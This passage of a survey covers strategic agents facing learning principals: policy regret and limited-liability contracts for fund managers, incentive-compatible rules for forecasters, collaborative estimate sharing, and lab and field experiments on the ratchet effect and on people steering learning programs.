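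A similar argument holds in general. If a manager puts in less effort than is best for the current round, working harder increases the manager's payoff now and can only improve the chance of later work. So no manager would choose so little effort in equilibrium. This assumes that the other managers don't react. If a rival responded to every good result by working harder, a manager might keep more business by doing less.

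Collina and colleagues use this to bound the endowment's policy regret, which here is how much more it would have earned by guaranteeing the contract to the best single manager. Ordinary regret counts only the returns that managers produced while competing. Managers would have worked no harder under a guarantee, so a bound on ordinary regret also bounds policy regret. This bound holds whatever the markets do, even if the managers' beliefs turn out to be wrong.

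Collina and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries a random manager in some rounds, scales up the results to make up for the managers it did not try, and passes them to multiplicative weights. With k options and T rounds, its policy regret is at most 2√k (log k)^(1/4) T^(3/4). For five options and returns between −1 and 1, this bound is about 0.16 per round after a million rounds. After 400 rounds, or a century of quarterly reviews, it is above 1 per round and guarantees very little.

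The ratchet effect doesn't arise here, because the contract stays the same and good results lead to more work. But the endowment has to keep its promise not to change the contract, since cutting the fees of its best managers would bring the ratchet effect back.

### A running tab instead of negative payments

Under a contract that pays the manager 20% of the return above the index, the manager owes the endowment money after any round in which the return falls below the index. Few managers would agree to this, and many could not pay. A contract has limited liability if the agent never has to pay the principal.

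Collina and colleagues have the endowment keep a running balance for each manager, adapting a scheme that Chassang designed for a single agent. The balance rises after good rounds and falls after bad ones. At the end of the game, the endowment pays the balance if it is positive and forgives it if it is negative. Paying for each good round and charging nothing for bad ones would reward erratic results. A manager with returns of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 would receive 0.14, although 20% of the total return is only 0.08.

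Forgiveness can leave a manager with no reason to work. Suppose a manager owes 12 with 20 rounds left. Even a return of 1 in every remaining round would earn back only 4 of the 12. The scheme therefore needs a way to stop managers from getting deep into debt.

Low ordinary regret isn't enough for this. Suppose the endowment hires manager A for 100 rounds, which return 1 each, and then manager B for 100 rounds, which return −0.6 each. Its total is 40. Suppose also that A would have returned −0.6 per round in the second half, and that B would have returned 0.3 per round in the first. Always hiring A would then have earned 40, and always hiring B would have lost 30. The index fund counts as 0 throughout. No fixed choice would have earned more than 40, so the endowment has no ordinary regret, but B still owes it 12.

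It does have swap regret, because replacing B with the index fund in just those 100 rounds would have saved 60. An endowment with low swap regret can't keep hiring a manager who loses money overall, because the index fund is always available. If its swap regret, measured in returns, is at most R, no manager's average debt exceeds 20% of R. Collina and colleagues conclude that the tab changes the managers' incentives very little, so the equilibria of the original game remain approximate equilibria with the tab.

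The proof seems to need a slightly stronger condition, that swap regret is low in nearly every run of the game and not only on average. The endowment forgives debts but still pays positive balances, so a bound on the average balance doesn't limit how much it forgives. For example, a manager who ends 10 ahead half the time and 10 behind half the time has an average balance of zero, but the endowment forgives 5 on average.

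The selection rule must also remain monotone. Collina and colleagues found that Blum and Mansour's standard algorithm for low swap regret is not monotone. In their example with three options and 100 rounds, improving one early result for an option lowers the probability of choosing it in the last round from 1.15% to 1.14%. A newer algorithm called TreeSwap is monotone, and they adapt it to the case where the principal sees only the chosen agent's result. The average swap regret then shrinks to zero, but their theorem doesn't give a rate.

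Managers also receive all their pay at the end of the game, so they have to trust the endowment to hand it over. The endowment could pay them during the game if its swap regret were low over every stretch of rounds that runs to the end of the game. Collina and colleagues know of algorithms that achieve this, but none that are also monotone.

### Forecasters who want to be followed

A principal may also want information from its agents rather than effort. The website FiveThirtyEight combined many pollsters' results into forecasts. It also published scores for the pollsters, and those with better scores tended to have more influence on the forecasts. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* suggests that pollsters in this position may report more extreme beliefs than they hold in order to rank higher.

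A common way to score a forecast is the quadratic loss, (p − r)², where p is the reported probability and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert minimises its expected quadratic loss by reporting the probability it believes. Losses with this property are called proper. But an expert who wants the principal to follow its advice cares about doing better than the other experts, and then a proper loss is not enough to make honest reporting its best strategy.

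*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez et al., 2021) gives an extreme example of a competition that rewards misreporting. An event has a probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1, and the forecaster with the lowest loss wins a prize. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is the best forecaster of the three, but she can't win unless her report is more extreme than Bob's or Charlie's. By reporting 1, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball prediction competition on Kaggle, a data science platform, admitted to skewing predictions.

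Multiplicative weights reacts more gently, but *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that experts can still gain by misreporting. Suppose eleven experts each have a weight of 1. After every event, the principal multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the expert's loss and the step size η is 0.5. It then follows each expert with probability equal to their share of the total weight. Ten experts report a probability of 0, and the eleventh believes the probability is 0.5.

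| Eleventh expert's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 14.89% | 8.05% | 11.47% |
| 0.62 | 15.65% | 7.47% | 11.56% |

The ten other experts each lose half their weight if the event happens and keep all of it if it doesn't. Any weight the eleventh expert keeps is therefore a larger share of the total if the event happens, so it shifts its report towards the outcome in which the others are wrong. The expert gains little from this, but the report the principal receives is off by 0.12.

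### Rules that reward honest forecasts

The incentive to exaggerate comes from dividing by the total weight, which itself depends on the outcome. Freeman and colleagues avoid this step. In their rule, called Weighted-Score Update (WSU), an expert with probability π of being followed moves to

π [1 − η(ℓ − ℓ̄)],

where ℓ̄ is the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their probabilities. The idea comes from betting. Each expert stakes a fraction η of its probability, and those who do better than average win some from those who do worse. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the principal has nothing to divide by.

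An expert's new probability now decreases linearly with its own loss, so its expected probability is highest when its expected loss is lowest. With a proper loss, the expert achieves this by reporting honestly. In the example with eleven experts, the eleventh expert's expected probability is 10.12% if it honestly reports 0.50 and 10.06% if it reports 0.62.

The principal can give experts an incentive to be honest without worsening the order of its general regret bound. With K experts, WSU has regret of at most 2√(T ln K) over T rounds, the same order as the best algorithms achieve when experts are always honest. With quadratic loss, the principal can do better if it knows the experts are honest. Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule could do so too.

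The forecasts used to test WSU came from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which about 300 people predicted each of the 267 American football games in the 2018–2019 season. WSU had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights on these forecasts. But both rules received the same reports, so the comparison leaves out any harm that multiplicative weights would cause by encouraging people to misreport.

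The problem is harder if the principal sees only the forecast of the expert it follows. Freeman and colleagues adapt WSU by having the principal sometimes pick an expert at random, and regret rises to order T^(2/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of parameters can improve the adapted rule's worst-case rate.

### Experts who look further ahead

Under WSU, an expert who cares only about the next round does best by reporting honestly. Freeman and colleagues show that an expert who looks two rounds ahead may still want to misreport. In their example with two experts, the first believes the next two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, while the second reports 0.4 and then 0.

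The first expert expects to do much better than its rival in the second round. Under WSU, it gains most from this if the two have equal weight when that round begins. It therefore moves its first report slightly towards its rival's, to avoid a large swing in their weights. With η = 0.5, its best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7. This raises its expected final probability by only about 0.000004. Freeman and colleagues didn't know whether the gain could be much larger in other cases.

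Frongillo and colleagues prove that forward-looking experts have an incentive to report almost honestly under the ordinary multiplicative weights algorithm if its step size, η, is small. Their version multiplies weights by an exponential function of the score. When η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from an expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report would give the expert a higher expected payoff whatever the others report. This holds for any combination of future rounds the experts care about. With a small step, one round barely changes the total weight, so an expert's chance of being followed is almost linear in its own score.

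The first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts limits the principal's regret over T rounds to 2√(10T log n), measured against the true beliefs of the best of n experts. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.005, every undominated report is within 0.02 of the expert's belief, and the regret is at most about 0.10 per round.

An agent's patience matters much less here than in repeated pricing, where the seller's unavoidable loss grows with the buyer's effective horizon. This is probably because the two sides' interests are closer. A buyer who reveals a high value is charged more, whereas an expert who reveals an accurate belief gains influence. The principal and the expert conflict only because of how the rule compares experts with each other, and the principal can reduce that conflict by reacting slowly.

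The result assumes that the experts believe events are independent, don't revise their beliefs after seeing others' forecasts, and plan their reports without reacting to what the others do. Frongillo and colleagues expect the result to hold for experts who do react, but have not proved it.

Exact honesty took longer to achieve. Freeman and colleagues had proposed a rule that keeps forward-looking experts exactly honest, but could show only in simulations that its regret shrinks over time. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem with a series of lotteries. Before each new round, the principal goes back over every earlier round, picks one expert at random for each, and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that earlier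 round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points.

An expert who is picked gets a point with probability 1/2 if its loss was 0 and 3/4 if its loss was 1. Reporting honestly minimises its expected loss, and so its chance of getting a point in that round. Because the lotteries are separate, having fewer points can only help the expert later, whichever future round it cares about. This holds only if the expert regards different rounds as independent, including the other experts' reports.

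The lotteries add a lot of noise. With N experts and T rounds, regret is of order √(TN), ignoring logarithms of T, compared with √(T log N) for the nearly honest method. For 100 experts and a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with about 2,100, ignoring constants. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly honest rule has regret this high, but they haven't proved it. In practice, a principal might accept slightly misstated reports to get lower regret.

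### Agents who build on a shared average

The experts above report a probability, and the principal decides whom to follow. In Befekadu's note on "global perspectives", the principal instead shares a weighted average of the agents' estimates. Agent i fits a model with parameters θ to its own data and wants to reduce the training loss J_i(θ), which measures how badly the model fits that data.

In each round, agent i receives its average, θ̄_i, and takes one step downhill from there:

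θ̄_i = Σ_j p_ij θ_j

new θ_i = θ̄_i − η ∇J_i(θ̄_i).

Here p_ij is the weight of agent j's estimate in the average for agent i, η is the step size, and ∇J_i is the slope of the training loss.

Suppose two agents are estimating a single number. The first agent's data give an estimate of 2 and the second's give 4, so their training losses are ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)². If they start at 2 and 4 and all the weights are 1/2, both receive an average of 3. With η = 0.5, the first agent then moves to 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the second to 3.5. The average is still 3, so every later round produces the same two estimates.

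The principal sets the weights by empirical likelihood, a statistical method that chooses probabilities to fit the data as well as possible while making certain averages hold exactly. It starts from weights w_ij, which are larger when its own private data for agents i and j are similar. It also tests each agent's model on a fresh observation and records the prediction error e_j. It then maximises Σ_i Σ_j w_ij log p_ij, subject to three conditions for every agent i:

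- The weights p_ij add up to 1.
- The weighted mean of the errors is μ.
- The weighted variance of the errors around μ is σ².

The principal chooses μ and σ² as well, and they are the same for all agents. The solution is

p_ij = w_ij / (1 + λ_i · g_j), where g_j = (e_j − μ, (e_j − μ)² − σ²).

The two numbers in λ_i adjust the starting weights until the conditions on the mean and variance hold.

These conditions don't favour accurate agents. If every error rose by 10, the principal could raise μ by 10 and keep the same weights. With two agents whose errors differ, only one pair of weights gives a mean error of μ, so both agents must receive the same average. If the similarity between their private data is the same in both directions, each weight is 1/2, even if the fresh observation is 2.5, which the first agent predicts perfectly.

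An earlier note, *A Decision-Theoretic Model for a Principal-Agent Collaborative Learning Problem* (Befekadu, 2024), does reward accuracy. Its agents "act together as a team", and the principal lowers an agent's weight exponentially as that agent's loss on a separate test set grows, much as the multiplicative weights algorithm does with experts. The note also gives a bound on the principal's total loss and a small example in which two agents fit a growth curve to a population of single-celled organisms.

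### What would make it a game

The agents in the 2026 note have training losses but no separate payoffs. They aren't paid, they don't compete for influence, and they report whatever their update produces. The note contains no incentive constraint, equilibrium, convergence theorem or experiment, and Befekadu acknowledges that conceptual and theoretical problems remain. It describes a way of sharing estimates, and to study manipulation we would have to add several things:

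- **Payoffs.** Each agent needs something to gain, such as a payment, more weight or a final average that suits it.
- **Reports.** An agent must be able to send the principal a number m_i that differs from its real estimate θ_i.
- **Information.** The model must specify what each agent knows about the principal's rule, the test data and the other agents.
- **An equilibrium concept.** If honesty is the goal, reporting θ_i must be a best response when the others are honest.

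The agents' incentives depend on the choice of payoffs. If the principal paid the two agents in the example according to their weights, they would have no reason to fit their data well, because each would get 1/2 anyway.

Suppose instead that each agent wants the shared average to be as close as possible to the value its own data suggest. The first agent wants 2 and the second wants 4. If both report honestly, the average is 3. But if the first agent reports 2, the second can report 6 and bring the average to 4, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

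If both agents exaggerate, the outcome depends on which reports the principal allows. If reports must be between 0 and 6, the first agent reports 0 and the second reports 6 in equilibrium. The average is 3, the same as with honest reports, but only because the limits are equally far from 3. If reports can be between 0 and 10, the first agent still reports 0 but the second reports 8, so the average is 4.

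A forward-looking agent would also consider how its report affects what the others learn. If the first agent follows Befekadu's update honestly and the second reports 6, the first starts its next step from 4 instead of 3, so its new estimate is 3 instead of 2.5. The second agent then needs to report only 5 to keep the average at 4.

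## Do people anticipate in practice how a principal learns?

In theory, a forward-looking agent considers how its action will affect every later round. In experiments, people do a simpler version of this. Many hold back when they know that good performance will worsen their terms and can see how much money they would lose. Far fewer hold back when the loss comes through a formula, even after months under the same scheme.

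### When everyone can see the rule

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid 229 people at a Texas university to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, 42 people earned $0.20 per letter throughout. They averaged 34.6 letters in the first period and, with practice, 44.7 in the second. Another 45 people also started at $0.20, but knew that their rate would fall to $0.10 in the second period if they finished more than 29 letters in the first. About three-quarters of the baseline group had passed 29.

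Under this rule, someone with the average baseline speed would earn $11.39 by working as fast as possible, and $14.74 by stopping at 29 letters in the first period. Cardella and Depew found strong evidence that people held back. Holding back also lowered their output in the second period, probably because they had practised less. A principal who causes agents to hold back can therefore lose output even after they stop doing so.

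The instructions gave participants both the threshold and the new rate, so they did not have to predict anything. The experiment shows that people will give up pay now for better terms later when the gain is large and obvious, but not that they can work out a principal's rule for themselves.

### Learning the rule through play

Other experiments had people play the principal too. In one by Chaudhuri, which Cardella and Depew describe, the principal set a quota and the agent chose an output. Most agents revealed in the first period whether their productivity was high or low. But the principals seldom raised the quota for agents who had revealed high productivity, so those agents would have gained little from hiding it.

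In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) studied a game between planners and firms in China. A productive firm could produce less in the first period to avoid a harder target in the second. Some players were students, and others were managers who had dealt with such planners at work. Play moved towards pooling, but only gradually and never completely.

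When Cooper and colleagues raised the payments fivefold, people played more strategically from the start. They also varied the instructions, describing the game in terms of planners and managers in some sessions and in neutral terms in others. The realistic wording made the participants who were managers more strategic but hardly affected the students. The managers' experience seems to have helped mainly when they recognised the situation.

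*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) describes an experiment in which a worker chose a high or low output and a firm then charged the worker a high or low fee for the job. Without competition, many able workers chose the low output at first to avoid the higher fee. Competition among either firms or workers almost eliminated this behaviour. When firms compete for workers, an able worker can leave for another firm if charged a higher fee, and so has little reason to hide their ability.

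### A warehouse where hardly anyone slowed down

The largest field test is in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023). It took place at a firm whose warehouse staff collect products for online orders. The firm pays a bonus that depends on a worker's output divided by a target rate. Abeler and colleagues randomly divided 1,294 new hires into two groups, which had the same targets in weeks 4 to 6. In the treatment group, each worker's target for weeks 7 to 9 was the average of their own speed and that of experienced staff in weeks 4 to 6. The control group's targets for weeks 7 to 9 didn't depend on their own speed in weeks 4 to 6.

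A typical worker in the treatment group who sped up by 1% in weeks 4 to 6 would raise the later target by about 0.5%, so the same work in weeks 7 to 9 would count for about 0.5% less. The worker would therefore lose roughly half the reward for extra speed three weeks later.

The treatment group worked only 0.1% more slowly than the control group in weeks 4 to 6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% slower to 1.0% faster. Even among workers who stayed long enough to get the full benefit of a lower target, the difference in week 6 was just 0.5% and not statistically significant. Yet the warehouse's workers did respond to money, since output rose 12.5% when the firm first introduced the bonus, with fixed targets, and 10.5% among the workers most similar to the new hires. Abeler and colleagues fitted a model to this response and calculated that fully rational workers in the treatment group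 would have slowed by at least 5.5%.

Impatience and fear of dismissal are unlikely explanations. The model allows for both, and the firm's policy was not to dismiss people for being slow. Perhaps the gain from taking the rule into account was too small to be worth working out. At the low end of the estimates, ignoring the rule cost a worker about 6% of an average weekly bonus, or roughly 0.6% of a week's pay. But other values that fit the data equally well imply much larger losses.

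### Making the link plain

Abeler and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 430 of the firm's warehouse workers, who clicked a button as often as they could in 90-second periods. Nobody could lose their job over it, and the later period came within minutes.

One group faced a rule like the one in the warehouse. Their target was 300 clicks in the first period and, in the second, the average of the worker's first-period clicks and a random number close to 300. For another group, the target stayed at 300, but whatever they earned in the first period was deducted from their pay for the second. Both groups completed the two periods twice.

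| How early effort hurts later pay | Average clicks in the early periods | Prediction for a fully rational worker | Workers who mentioned the link when asked for the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the later target | 440 | At most 397 | 19% |
| Early pay comes off later pay | 337 | 347 | 44% |

Another group clicked about 350 times even when extra clicks earned nothing. Workers under the deduction rule therefore slowed to about the same speed as people who clicked for no reward.

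The two rules differ in how strongly they discourage early clicks, as well as in clarity. For someone who clicks 440 times in both periods, an extra early click reduces later pay by about half of what it earns now under the target rule, and by the full amount under the deduction rule. Part of the gap between 440 and 337 may therefore come from the deduction rule's stronger incentive. The model's predictions account for this difference, and workers under the target rule still clicked at least 10% more than predicted.

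Abeler and colleagues ran a follow-up on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out what makes the link between early clicks and later pay hard to notice. They changed the deduction rule in three steps, each of which weakened the response. They first added a random number to the target, then made early clicks raise the later target instead of reducing later pay, and finally described the effect in units of output rather than money.

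They also gave workers the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. Warehouse workers who got at most one right essentially didn't respond to the target rule, while those who got two or three right slowed down somewhat. Scores on a separate test of reasoning backwards from the end of a game were not systematically related to how workers responded. Failing to notice the link may therefore matter more than being unable to plan ahead.

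In the journal version, Abeler and colleagues (2025) conclude that even a slightly opaque incentive can greatly change behaviour. This could explain why experience had so little effect. A worker who learns from experience to expect most of the later loss may keep working much harder than one who expects all of it.

In the model, the firm's profits and the total surplus are higher when workers miss the link, so a principal may prefer a complicated rule to a clear one. Missing the link hurts workers if the contract stays the same. But if they understood the link fully, the firm might set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus, and some workers would be worse off than if they had missed it.

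### When one worker has little influence

Cardella and Depew also tested groups of seven, where everyone's rate fell if four or more people finished more than 29 letters. Each person now had a reason to work at full speed and let the others hold back, and the 42 people tested showed very little sign of restricting their output. When another 49 people faced the same rule but could first talk among themselves for three minutes, output restriction returned, so people had understood the incentive but needed to coordinate.

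The warehouse firm ran a similar test with 1,447 workers over ten months. Each month, everybody's target was the treatment group's average speed from the month before. That group slowed by about 1.0% overall. The slowdown grew from almost nothing in the first month to 1.3% by the end, but this increase was not statistically significant. One worker has little effect on an average, so a weak response is less surprising here than in the trial with individual targets.

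A minority of these workers do seem to have understood the scheme and looked ahead, although the average for the whole workforce doesn't show it. Abeler and colleagues could match 154 of the workers to their results in the later online experiment. In the treatment group, workers who showed one standard deviation more awareness of the link online had slowed down by a further 6% to 7% in the warehouse.

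Möhlmann and Zalmanson describe Uber drivers who agree to log off at the same time, wait for the shortage of cars to push up fares, and then log back in. Interviews with drivers and posts on an online forum show that some drivers understand how the platform reacts and discuss how to use this. This evidence doesn't establish how many drivers take part, how far fares rise, or whether the higher fares make up for the time offline.

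The drivers also have an easier task than the warehouse workers, because they can watch the fare change within minutes. And because surge pricing responds to how many drivers are available at the moment, they can create a false shortage without misleading the platform about their own costs or abilities.

### Why rising targets prove little

*The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, finds that companies raised managers' targets after good performance, but managers who had done well found their next target easier to meet. A higher target discourages effort only if it rises by more than the manager's prospects have improved. The study therefore rejects the idea that these managers had a reason to hold back to avoid higher targets, which is known as the ratchet effect.

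The pattern was stronger where managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term promises were more credible. This fits the theory, since a principal who can commit has less need to punish good results. However, the surveys measure how difficult managers think their targets are, and managers might call a target easy for other reasons.

A field experiment at a tree-planting firm gives more direct evidence, because the researchers could compare planters' output with a control period instead of inferring a motive from how targets moved. Cardella and Depew report that Bellemare and Shearer found that planters worked more slowly during a trial period when low productivity could earn them a higher piece rate afterwards.

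### Teaching a learning algorithm

Influencing an opponent that keeps learning takes more foresight than avoiding a single change in pay. In *Rage against the machines* (Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, 2010), people played over the internet against computer programs without being told how the programs learned. One program best-responded, another used fictitious play (responding to the opponent's average past behaviour), and the others learned by imitation, reinforcement or trial and error. People often tried to steer the programs, and every program except the imitator could be exploited.

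The earlier example of two firms whose software chose their output also shows why imitation might be harder to exploit. With honest cost reports, each firm produced 1/6 and earned 1/36. Suppose a person now runs one firm and a program runs the other. If the person raises output to 1/4, they earn only 1/48 in the first round, because the program still produces 1/6. What happens next depends on the program:

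- If it best-responds to the last round, it cuts its output to 1/8, and the person earns 1/32 from then on. Two such rounds make up for the initial loss, and every later round is a gain.
- If it copies whichever firm earned more, it also raises its output to 1/4. The price then falls to the cost of 1/2 per unit, and neither firm earns anything.

A person has to look only three rounds ahead to see the benefit of teaching the first program. In the theory of repeated pricing, a buyer may have to look much further ahead, for example by refusing a good price seventeen times in a row to get a lower one. A player might also raise output by chance and keep it there because it is profitable, without having predicted the program's response.

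Camerer and colleagues looked for strategic teaching between people. They fitted a model with a mix of adaptive and sophisticated players to data from several games, including a repeated trust game in which lenders decide whether to lend and borrowers decide whether to repay. A borrower who repays early loans gives up money now to keep the lenders lending. The mixed model predicted play better than one in which everyone adapts to experience. This evidence is indirect, because the estimated number of teachers depends on how the model assumes everyone else learns.

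Garcia Segura and colleagues, and Weis and colleagues, trained software agents that also learned to steer their opponents, but those opponents had the same kinds of choices as the agents and could not set pay or prices. These results therefore don't show whether a software agent, on first meeting a principal that can set pay or prices, would work out the principal's learning rule and hold back, as people did once they could see what they would lose by performing well.
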